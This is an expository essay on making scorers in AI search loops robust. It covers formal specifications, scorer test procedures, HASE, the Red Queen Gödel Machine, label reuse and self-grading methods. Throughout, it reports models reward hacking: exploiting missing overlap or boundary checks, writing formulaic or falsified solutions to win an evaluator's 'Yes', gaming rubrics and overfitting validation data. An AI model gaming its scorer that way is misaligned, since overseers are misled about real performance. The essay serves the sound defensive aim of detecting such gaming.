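Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. The specification and the checker together form a pass-or-fail scorer. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them. Loopholes are therefore more likely to be in the specification than in the proof.

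A specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers might require each number in the output to be at most as large as the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains no pair in the wrong order. Requiring the output to have the right length doesn't help much, since the program can return a row of zeros. Also requiring it to contain the same values isn't enough, because [3, 1, 3] could become [1, 1, 3]. If every value must occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, only one output is correct for each input. But the specification still sets no time limit, so the program could try every possible order until it finds the right one, which would take far too long for a list of 30 numbers.

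Real specifications have similar gaps. The blog kirancodes discusses a compression library with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original data. A pair of programs that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. A discovery loop could use the theorem as a gate, but it would also need to score how small the compressed files are. The theorem also covers only data that the library has compressed, not damaged or malicious files.

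A builder can look for such gaps by trying to prove that a useless program meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. Useless programs are usually short, so these proofs tend to be easy.

A model that writes both the specification and the proof could choose a property that is easy to prove. Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, limited this freedom in a project they announced in October 2026. Claude derived the specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude proved the absence of crashes, under stated conditions, for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. Rocq checked the proofs. The project also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder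 that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

Each specification starts from an existing test, so people can recognize its purpose, but a model can still make errors when translating the test into mathematics. The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a model of Linux. They also cover safety but not usefulness, so an image decoder that rejects every image would count as safe because it never crashes. Claude repaired some of the bugs it found and then proved the repaired versions safe. Anyone who uses this method should also run a library's ordinary tests after each repair to check that the library still works.

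Sometimes a program can generate the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating mathematics from Rocq to Lean. The tool reads the original and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so the translating model cannot influence how it is graded. AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct. People solved six very hard cases, and the models then completed the rest. This works for translation because the original defines what is correct, but a search for something new has no original to compare against.

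Otherwise, people have to read the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean. The company had Claude write a document showing each formal statement next to its English version, which made the review much easier. The reviewers didn't have to read the proofs, because Lean checks those.

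Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, had the advantage of an existing formal statement of the theorem. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a program confirmed that the proved statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mereja also reports that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's core briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Proofs of important results are therefore worth running through a second, independent checker, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

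### A test procedure

Tests for the circle scorer, for example, should check that it returns 0 for any invalid packing. Someone other than the scorer's author should choose the test candidates, or take them from published results. If a model misreads the problem and writes both the scorer and its tests, the tests will probably contain the same mistake.

| Candidate | Correct score | Faulty result | Likely fault |
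|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid with a small circle in one gap | 2.541 | 0 | No tolerance for rounding |
| Best known packing | About 2.636 | Ranks below the grid | Score has the wrong direction |
| 100 circles of radius 0.05 in a 10 × 10 grid | 0 | 5 | Nothing counts the circles |
| 26 circles of radius 0.5, all at the centre | 0 | 13 | No overlap test |
| 26 circles of radius 0.5 with NaN as coordinates | 0 | 13 | Tests let invalid numbers through |
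| The 5 × 5 grid packing, shifted right by 0.01 | 0 | 2.541 | No test at the right edge |
| The 5 × 5 grid packing, small circle enlarged to 0.05 | 0 | 2.55 | Overlap test misses some pairs |

1. Score candidates that are known to be good, and check their order as well as their scores. A check of the order would have caught the reversed scorer in the Infinity Machine. Good candidates also show whether the scorer is too strict. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 comes out slightly below 0.2, so a scorer without any tolerance rejects the grid, whose circles touch exactly.

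A tolerance creates a small loophole, as in EurekAgent's circle packing. If the boundary and overlap tests allow errors of up to ε, the scorer can close the loophole by subtracting ε from every radius before adding up the radii. The smaller circles then satisfy the original rules, apart from rounding errors. For 26 circles and a tolerance of 0.000001, this lowers the score by 0.000026.

2. Try trivial candidates, such as an empty answer, a constant, the unchanged input, far too many objects, or invalid numbers. The special value NaN ("not a number") deserves a test of its own because every less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. A scorer that rejects two circles if their distance is less than the sum of their radii will never reject circles with NaN coordinates. The safer version accepts them only if the distance is at least the sum of the radii.

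3. Take a good candidate and break one rule at a time. For the circles, a script can make each of the 325 pairs overlap in turn, which would expose a scorer that compares each circle only with the next one on the list. Then break the scorer itself by deleting one of its tests. If every candidate still gets the same score, the set contains no candidate for that rule and needs one.

4. Set a plausibility ceiling. The 26 circles don't overlap, so their areas πrᵢ² add up to at most 1, and the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. Any higher score proves that the scorer is wrong. A lower alarm, at 2.65 for example, can pause the search so that a person can look at the candidate. It should not reject the candidate automatically, because a score of 2.65 could be a real discovery.

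If no such bound is available, developers can test the scorer on a version of the problem with a known answer. In the best packing of a single circle, the circle has a radius of 0.5, so a search that finds a higher score has found a flaw in the scorer. The impossible area in the triangle problem was discovered in the same way.

5. Run a short search for exploits with the same solver that will do the real search. Ask it for the highest score it can get by any means, inside a sandbox, and read the best candidates as well as any whose score suddenly jumped. Each exploit should become a permanent test candidate. Then repair the scorer, run all the tests again and repeat the search until it finds nothing new. This need not be expensive: the 100-iteration searches that Cheng and colleagues list cost at most $30 each. For a scorer that uses a language model, the search should include attempts at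 prompt injection.

Finding no exploits in a short search is weak evidence that rare ones don't exist. If 1% of candidates were exploits and candidates were independent, an ordinary trial search of 300 candidates would still contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So a trial that finds none can only rule out rates above roughly 1%, and at that rate a search with 10,000 candidates would contain about 100 exploits. A long search also builds on its best candidates and reaches designs that no short trial would produce, so the plausibility alarm should stay on throughout the search.

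These tests also cannot show that the scorer measures the right thing. The engine with the incomplete vocabulary passed because nobody thought to test outputs that needed the missing part. The people who will use the result are best placed to spot such omissions, so they should see a few high-scoring candidates from the trial search before the long one begins.

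## Changing the scorer during a search when a trusted check exists

Tests before the search won't find every flaw in a scorer, so a loop may have to change its scorer partway through. If the project has a trusted check, the check can decide which changes to accept. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the current scorer and give it a version number.
2. Search for a fixed stretch, and store each score with the version that produced it.
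3. Run the trusted check on some of the candidates and compare its verdicts with the scorer's. Include a few low-scoring candidates. A scorer that is too strict keeps good candidates away from the top, so checking only the winners would never expose it.
4. Save every disagreement as a test case. Accept a revised scorer only if it agrees with the trusted check better than the current one does. Higher scores are no argument for a revision, and neither is a good rating from the current scorer, which tends to preserve its own flaws.
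5. After a change, discard the scores that the old version gave, and rescore any candidate that the search may still build on.
6. Freeze the new scorer and continue.

Step 4 keeps the scorer from getting weaker, because dropping a test no longer helps a new scorer get accepted. Step 5 removes the effects of earlier mistakes. If an old scorer gave 13 to an arrangement of overlapping circles and that score stayed in the database, no valid packing could displace that arrangement.

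### HASE: repairing a scorer from its own mistakes

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* describes HASE, a system from July 2026 in which one small language model, Qwen3-8B, both writes candidates and edits the scorer's code. The model also trains during the search, with the scores as its reward.

The search runs in phases. During each phase, the editable scorer grades every submission. At the end of the phase, HASE sends selected submissions to a trusted check that the model cannot edit. If the scorer and the check disagree about a submission, HASE adds it to the mismatch set, a growing collection of cases that the scorer got wrong.

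An edit to the scorer earns a reward only when the scorer and the trusted check disagree on some cases, and the reward is proportional to how much the edit improves agreement on those cases. HASE makes an edit permanent only at the end of a phase, and only if the edit resolves more of the mismatches, the scorer's interface is intact, and the scorer still handles a set of older cases correctly.

In the circle-packing experiment, the first scorer tested only whether the numbers and radii were valid. The model soon exploited the missing tests:

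| Stage | Tests in the scorer | Scorer's result | Trusted check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Valid numbers and radii | 35.459643 | 0 |
| After the first repair | Also boundary and overlap, with an overlap tolerance of 10⁻⁸ | 2.607072 | 2.607072 |
| Later candidate | The same | Above 0 | 0 |
| After the second repair | Overlap tolerance of 10⁻¹² | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

A sum of 35.46 means an average radius of about 1.36, so a typical circle was larger than the square. HASE repaired this, and the search continued with valid packings until one used the loose tolerance. The final score matches AlphaEvolve's result.

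Shrinking each radius by half the loose tolerance would have removed the overlaps and lowered the sum of the radii by only 0.00000013. The trusted check still gave the packing a score of 0 because it rejects any invalid packing. A builder who sees a mismatch like this should measure how far the candidate is from being valid, since a tiny correction may be enough to make it valid.

The researchers set up these flaws themselves. They describe the circle scorer as incomplete, and they had a complete test from the start, which served as the trusted check. Anyone who only wanted good packings would have used that test for every candidate. The experiment shows that a model can reconstruct missing rules from a few rejected candidates, which would be useful if the trusted check were too slow or expensive to run each time. It is weaker evidence that a model can correct flaws nobody planned.

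The researchers repeated the experiment on a problem that asks for 11 points inside an equilateral triangle, arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. This time, the first scorer did not check whether the points were inside the triangle, a vulnerability they describe as intentional. The model placed points far outside the triangle and scored 0.027076, while the trusted check gave 0. After the repair, the search reached a valid score of 0.036082. An alarm for implausibly high scores would have missed the exploit, because its score was lower than this later valid one.

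Training also contributed to that result. When the researchers repaired the scorer but stopped training the model, the valid score stalled at 0.021880. But a model that trains on a flawed scorer for a whole phase learns to exploit it. Discarding old scores does not undo that learning, although further training under the repaired scorer can.

The mismatch set covers only the cases that have come up so far, and a repair can introduce a new error. The paper includes two versions of the repaired circle scorer. The earlier one accepts a circle only if it lies inside the square, while the later one rejects a circle only if it crosses an edge, so a radius of NaN passes every test. Neither version counts the circles. Other parts of the software may catch both problems, but a builder could rule them out by adding the test candidates from the previous section to the cases that every revision must pass.

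For a finance task, the researchers left the scorer fixed because they thought software that simulates trading on past data was too complex or risky to repair automatically.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: replacing a scorer

HASE edits one scorer, whereas the Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) produces new scorers alongside the candidates and replaces the old scorer when a better one appears. Iacob and colleagues presented RQGM in June 2026 and revised it in October. It keeps an archive of workspaces, each of which might contain an AI agent that writes papers, another that reviews them, and a third that rewrites the code of all three. Each new workspace therefore has a new reviewer that could become the scorer.

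RQGM divides the search into epochs and keeps the scorer fixed within each one. At the end of an epoch, it compares the current scorer with its challengers on examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. It ranks the scorers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, a value that the true accuracy has about a 95% chance of exceeding. A challenger with 9 correct answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.64, and one with 85 out of 100 gets 0.78. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy, because 9 out of 10 could easily be luck. If a challenger ties with the current scorer, RQGM keeps the current one.

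This rule limits the loss from a bad replacement to 2η. Suppose every estimate is within η = 0.05 of the scorer's true accuracy, and a challenger with an estimate of 0.80 replaces the old scorer. The challenger's true accuracy is at least 0.75. The old scorer's estimate was at most 0.80, so its true accuracy is at most 0.85. The replacement can therefore reduce true accuracy by at most 0.10.

The limit applies to each replacement separately, so losses from several replacements can add up. It also depends on a realistic value for η. With 100 labels and an accuracy of 80%, sampling alone causes errors of up to about 8 percentage points in either direction, so a replacement could lose 16 points. The limit also covers only flaws that the labels can reveal.

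After replacing a scorer, RQGM erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates its rankings. It keeps other results, such as whether a program passed its tests. In a blog post about an earlier version, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe erasure as the most important step. When they kept the old scores as an experiment, the archive's ranking hardly changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. The new scorer had little influence because the old scores outnumbered the new ones. With erasure, the ranking changed substantially, but the most successful line of descent survived.

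Replacing the scorer erases earlier evaluations, which may then have to be redone, so RQGM allows replacements less and less often, after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a search with 12,288 evaluations, the last opportunity comes after 8,192. Even if RQGM replaced its scorer at every opportunity and had to redo all earlier evaluations each time, it would redo at most 16,383. With an opportunity after every 100 evaluations, it might have to redo about 750,000.

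### What the replacements achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared RQGM with a similar search whose scorer stayed fixed. For coding, they used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks with reliable tests. Both searches used the tests, and RQGM added an AI reviewer that judged whether each change to the code solved the task. RQGM's best coder passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the other search's best passed 21 (75.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. RQGM also used more tokens to find its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million. On an older benchmark with 166 held-out tasks, RQGM scored 71.7% and the other search 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

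In the DeepSWE search, RQGM replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but every reviewer before the final one approved nearly all changes, including most of those that failed the tests. On changes that an earlier reviewer had also judged, the final reviewer approved 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, and 47% of the correct ones, down from 89%. RQGM found its best coder after the third replacement, when reviewers were still approving nearly everything, so their verdicts probably did little to select that coder. A scorer can beat its predecessor on the labels and still be nearly useless, so builders should also set a minimum accuracy for any new scorer.

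In the reward-design experiment, the language model wrote reward functions for a four-legged robot, and a fixed measure scored how well the trained robot walked. RQGM added harder walking tasks with an obstacle at two points in the search that the researchers had chosen in advance, but it did not replace the measure with a model-written one. The researchers then tested whether the resulting agents could write rewards for jumping, a task that none of the searches had used. The average height was 0.365 metres for searches with obstacles and 0.306 for those without, counting a reward function that failed to load as zero. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without. These results support changing the test during a search, but they aren't evidence about letting a model write the test.

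Paper writing has no objective test, so the AI reviewer was the only scorer. The labels were real decisions on human-written papers, half of which had been accepted. The best reviewer from the fixed-scorer search agreed with 88% of these decisions, but it favoured AI-written papers. It accepted 45% of the human-written papers and 64% to 86% of the papers by three AI writers. The labels could not reveal this bias because none of the labelled papers were written by AI.

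To remedy this, RQGM collected the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score was its accuracy on papers that people had accepted, a quarter was its accuracy on papers that people had rejected, and a quarter was its rejection rate for the collected AI papers. A reviewer that rejected everything would score only 0.5, the same as one that accepted everything. The search settled on a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of those by RQGM's writers.

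After the change, the reviewer agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, down from 84% for the best earlier reviewer. It had also become stricter with human-written papers, accepting fewer than the conferences, which had accepted half of them. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good. No human reviewer read the collected AI-written papers, so nobody had established that they were as good as the human-written ones or that they deserved rejection.

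This also limits what can be concluded from the writers' results. On average, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by RQGM's writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-scorer search, at about the same search cost. One of the four was RQGM's own reviewer, but without it the averages are 42.0% and 25.7%, so the advantage does not depend on it. The reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 1% of the fixed-scorer writer's papers and another accepted 64%. The results show that AI reviewers accept more of RQGM's papers, but not whether those papers are better science.

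Mathematical proofs allow a better test of the scorers because human grades exist for them. The researchers ran RQGM with and without replacing its proof grader, then compared the resulting graders on 548 proofs. The grader from the full method agreed with the human grade on 67.3% of the proofs. The graders from two searches that never replaced the scoring grader agreed on 56.0% and 65.7%. Replacement may help, but the evidence is weak because each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

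### How labels wear out

The trusted check for circle packing gives the right answer for any packing, however often the loop runs it. A set of labels is only a sample, so a loop that compares many scorers on it starts to select scorers that match those labels by chance.

How quickly a set of labels stops giving reliable measurements depends on whether earlier results influence which scorers are tested later. Suppose a loop uses n = 10,000 labels to measure the accuracy of k = 1,000 scorers. If it chooses all the scorers before checking any results, the largest error grows roughly like √(ln k / n), which is about 0.026 here. More exactly, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that all 1,000 measurements are within 2.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. Doubling the number of scorers hardly changes this bound.

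A discovery loop works differently, because it uses each result to decide what to try next. The error can then grow like √(k / n), which is about 0.32 in this example. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove this with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where participants predict hidden yes-or-no labels and see a score for each attempt:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
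2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
3. For each label, submit the majority answer among these lists.

Each surviving list matches the hidden labels slightly better than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k lists and n labels, the vote's advantage on the leaderboard grows in proportion to √(k / n). For 1,000 lists and 10,000 labels, the final submission would score about 57% on the leaderboard but 50% on fresh labels, because the vote contains nothing that helps predict new data.

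This can happen without anyone intending an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common procedure. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no prediction could be right more than half the time. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, which was no longer an independent test because the analyst had used it to choose the features.

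Comparisons on a small set of labels can be unreliable even without adaptive questions. With 100 labels and just 20 scorers chosen in advance, the Hoeffding calculation allows errors of up to 18 percentage points. RQGM compared its reviewers on 100 papers, and the proof-grading search also used 100 labelled proofs for its comparisons. It reduces the risk by hiding the results from the agent that rewrites the code, but the search still uses them for selection.

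### Making labels last longer

Dwork and colleagues propose the reusable holdout, which answers questions about the held-out data while revealing as little as possible. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs one set of labels that the loop may use freely and another that stays hidden. For each new scorer, it does the following:

1. It measures the scorer's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the accuracy on the open set. The loop learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
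3. If they differ by more, it returns the accuracy on the hidden set with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so the loop cannot find the hidden value by trial and error. For example, if a scorer matches 91% of the open labels and 90% of the hidden ones, the algorithm returns 91%. If the scorer matches 95% and 82%, the algorithm returns about 82% and the budget shrinks.

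Thresholdout prevented the false success in the simulation with random labels. In a second simulation, where 20 features did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden labels, as long as few questions exceed the threshold. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a different method, points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of labels.

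Thresholdout's proof requires far more data than most projects have. To keep errors below 0.1 on 1,000 questions with 95% certainty, the formula by Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.7 million hidden labels, even if the budget allows only one large disagreement. Their simulation used 10,000 hidden labels and less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout is a sensible precaution for smaller projects, but they can't rely on its guarantee.

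Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and better suited to deciding whether a loop should replace its scorer. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded. Otherwise it returns the old one again. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing about the labels, and with a margin of 0.05 the score can improve only about 20 times.

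The table compares how the errors grow with 10,000 labels, leaving out constant factors. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission.

| Scorers compared | All chosen in advance, √(ln k / n) | Adaptive, with the Ladder, ∛(ln k / n) | Adaptive, with every score visible, √(k / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.077 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.088 | 0.32 |
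| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.097 | 1.00 |

Blum and Hardt also describe a version that calculates the margin from the data. The margin is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scorers' errors on each labelled example, divided by √n, where n is the number of examples. Suppose two scorers give different verdicts on 10 of 100 labelled examples. The margin is then about 0.03, so the new scorer must be right on at least seven of those ten, since six would give it an advantage of only 0.02. This is a lenient test, roughly equivalent to a significance level of 15%, and a builder who expects to compare many scorers could require a larger margin.

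In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score stayed close to the truth while an ordinary leaderboard's did not. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The ranking was almost the same as the original, so the method did not obstruct honest participants. But little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the real data could not show how well the Ladder protects against it.

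The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel searches that share a set of labels and exchange results have the same problem. A builder can avoid it by running one Ladder for all of them, so that a new scorer has to beat the best one found in any of the searches.

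Reuse does not always do this much damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on old machine-learning benchmarks have largely carried over to new test data, even after years of reuse. But in its own experiments, when AI research agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A discovery loop that selects scorers by their accuracy on a few labels applies similar pressure, even without such instructions.

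A project should therefore divide its labels before the search. The loop can use one part for a limited number of scorer comparisons, and the rest should be held in reserve. If a newly accepted scorer is much less accurate on part of the reserve than on the comparison labels, those comparison labels are no longer reliable and the project needs new ones. Any reserved labels used for this test then count as used too. The loop must also have no access to the reserve. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a project that assembled its final test data only after the search had ended. It warns that an agent with internet access could download such data itself, so removing the files from its workspace may not be enough.

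## Changing the scorer when trusted answers are scarce or missing

Choosing a scorer by its accuracy on trusted labels works badly when labels are scarce. Suppose one scorer is right 80% of the time, another is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. On ten labelled examples, the better scorer gets more right in only about 60% of comparisons, and the worse one gets more right in 22%. A project with so few labels has to use the labels differently or choose its scorers by another signal. Most systems that try this improve an AI agent, so their candidates are new versions of the agent's instructions or weights.

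### True answers in 1% of the prompts

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics without true answers. After each solution, an evaluator model read the problem and the solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model being trained was also the evaluator, so the scorer changed with every training step.

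At first this worked about as well as training on true answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. But when the researchers trained the model for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that got a "Yes" even when they were wrong. In some, it repeated the final answer over and over or called it the only logical conclusion. In one problem, Danny has ordered food for $15 and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer as 12 before calculating anything, put the current total at $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

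Freezing the scorer would not have been enough to prevent this. When Rentschler and Roberts used other models with frozen weights as evaluators, accuracy under two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, also peaked and then began to fall. They also averaged the rewards from a panel of four evaluators of different origin (the model itself, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral). The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found formulaic arguments that most of the panel accepted.

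A few true answers did help. For a fraction of the prompts, the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answer before asking the same question. With true answers in 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also contribute. Raising the probability of a "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward, but if an evaluator given the right answer assigns a wrong one a probability of 0.001, the reward drops by about 6.8. If this happens on one prompt in a hundred, the loss averaged over all prompts is about 0.07, almost as much as the exploit gains on the other prompts.

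This remedy needs problems with known answers that an evaluator can compare with the solver's, and the solver must not see the known answers. In another experiment, the researchers put the true answer into the solver's prompt during training and replaced it with a random number in the test. Models tended to justify the random number, even those trained with a reward for matching the true answer. One model correctly calculated a total of 366 downloads, then changed one month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach the 540 in its prompt. Asking the evaluator whether the reasoning led logically from the question to an answer mostly prevented this, and test accuracy exceeded 80%.

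### Ten reference items and a hidden audit set

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents Double Ratchet, which uses its few reference items to choose the scorer. The scorer combines small detectors, each of which looks for a particular drawback in an output. One loop evolves this combination while another evolves the agent's skills. The first loop trains the scorer to agree with ten reference items and uses consensus over unlabelled outputs as a further constraint. A second reference set, which this loop never reads, serves as an audit.

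The audit is important because a scorer can match all ten items by luck. If each item has a pass-or-fail label and 1,000 scorers guess at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will match all ten.

The researchers compared Double Ratchet with the same skill loop driven by the true metric or, where none existed, by the best available rubric. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet improved scores by 88% to 110% as much as the comparison loop did.

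Without the safeguards on the reference items, the scorer collapsed into a vacuous detector. An extreme example is a detector that never finds a fault and so gives every output full marks. Removing the rules for adding and retiring detectors did not cause a collapse, so the protection came from the safeguards on the reference items.

In report writing, the agent still developed skills that gamed the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and a single detector repaired the scorer. A second judge, which took the task into account, then preferred the new reports to those from before the search in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. This is a modest standard, because a report can improve on the starting version and still contain serious errors. The gaming also shows that ten reference items and a hidden set do not replace a check from outside the loop.

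### DUET: labels only for choosing the final version

*DUET*, a system from October (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026), uses no labels in its updates. It uses a small labelled validation set only to choose which version of the solver and the scorer to keep and when to stop.

The solver and the scorer, which they call the grader, are both AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. DUET changes only their instructions, which are empty at the start in most experiments. Each round has three steps:

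1. The solver works on a batch of tasks. DUET favours tasks whose scores have recently changed a lot, because they are more likely to reveal something new.
2. The grader inspects the results with its own tools, for example by opening a workbook and running code on it. It gives each result a score and a written critique.
3. An update agent revises the grader's instructions in odd rounds and the solver's in even ones. It compares the critiques with the actual files and looks at how earlier changes worked out. A limit on the number of edits falls from four to two during the search.

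DUET does not use higher scores as a reason to keep a new grader, so it does not directly reward leniency. But it also does not require a test showing that the new grader is better. During updates, it relies on the update agent's judgement and the edit limit.

In the table, the grader's result is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that the benchmark's own evaluator prefers. Ties count as half, and all results are averages over three runs.

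| Benchmark | Solver before | Solver after | Grader before | Grader after | Pairs in grader test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 92.8 | 96.5 | 67.9 | 75.0 | 78 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 80.3 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 25 |
| GDPval (professional workbooks) | 47.6 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 78.5 | 34 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 84.7 | 71.9 | 72.8 | 95 |

Both agents improved on all four benchmarks, but two of the grader's gains are too small to mean much. The 0.6-point gain on τ²-Bench amounts to about half a pair across the three runs combined. The larger gains came on pairs that the researchers had designed to mislead. In the finance test, the worse answer always had more citations, so a grader had to check whether the sources supported each answer.

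The solver improved substantially on τ²-Bench and SpreadsheetBench although the grader hardly did, so better grading explains little of those gains. DUET's solver also beat those from SkillOpt and GEPA, which keep the grader fixed, but these methods differ from DUET in other ways too. A closer comparison is with a version of DUET that used the benchmark's own evaluator as a fixed scorer, whose solvers reached 96.0, 86.1, 54.9 and 84.7, in the order of the table. A grader that started with no instructions was therefore about as useful to the solver as the benchmark's evaluator.

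Gao and colleagues tested DUET on GDPval without the validation labels. They ran it for 50 rounds and kept the last version of each agent. The solver scored 53.1, compared with 52.2 when they used the labels to choose the version. The grader scored 74.0 instead of 78.5, still above its starting value of 68.4. However, GDPval's validation set contains only three tasks, so it may have had little influence even when it was used.

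The grader's improvement is also fragile. In the finance test, it disappeared when the researchers removed the edit limit (67.2) and shrank when they updated both agents in every round (70.1). When the grader's first instructions told it to be biased and ignore accuracy, its score rose only from 68.0 to 68.8. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the grader's score rose from 45.0 to 55.0 on SpreadsheetBench, where chance is 50, and fell slightly on τ²-Bench.

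### DecoEvo: judging a rubric without the solver's score

DecoEvo, by Chen and colleagues, doesn't use labels even to choose the final version. Its scorer is a rubric, a list of criteria with points, which a language model writes separately for each question. The model follows written principles for making rubrics, and DecoEvo revises these principles during the search. Two audits determine whether a revision stays:

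- *Coverage*: an auditor reads the question and the rubric, but no answers, and rates from 0 to 1 how well the rubric covers what the question requires. The auditor has guidelines based on the benchmark's public description.
- *Discrimination*: the solver answers the same question several times, and DecoEvo picks pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. The auditor first decides which answer is better without seeing the rubric or the scores. Then it reads the rubric and explains what the rubric missed. A revision succeeds on a pair if the new rubric puts the preferred answer ahead by a set margin.

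DecoEvo accepts a revision if it improves the score on at least one of two audits by more than a margin δ and lowers neither score by more than a tolerance η. It measures these changes on questions that the model revising the principles has not seen.

For example, a patient on blood thinners asks about painkillers. The rubric gives five points for accuracy and five for clarity, and two answers both score 9 out of 10. Only one warns about bleeding, and the auditor prefers it. A revised rubric adds five points for warnings, so the answer with the warning gets 14 out of 15 (93%) and the other gets 9 out of 15 (60%). The average score drops from 90% to 77%. A loop that selects rubrics by the solver's score would reject this revision, but DecoEvo accepts it because the rubric now gives the two answers different scores.

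Chen and colleagues tested this difference with a version of DecoEvo that proposed revisions in the same way but accepted them if they raised the solver's score. The table shows the average score across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and research questions, graded with official rubrics that the loop had no access to.

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
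| Fixed rubric principles (SkillOpt) | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Revisions accepted by solver's score | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| DecoEvo | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Selecting rubrics by the solver's score did worse than keeping the principles fixed in 13 of the 15 model-benchmark combinations, and worse than no optimization in seven. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the loop's own score was still 89.1 at the end, although the official score had peaked and then declined. The versions differ only in how they accept revisions, so these results are strong evidence that the selection signal caused the lower scores.

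Extra computation does not explain DecoEvo's advantage over SkillOpt. DecoEvo used 1.89 times as many tokens on HealthBench with GPT-4o, but giving SkillOpt a similar budget raised its score by only 0.4 points, compared with DecoEvo's 3.6. The most important safeguard was testing revisions on unseen questions before accepting them. Without it, HealthBench scores fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. Letting the auditor see the rubric before choosing an answer lowered scores by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

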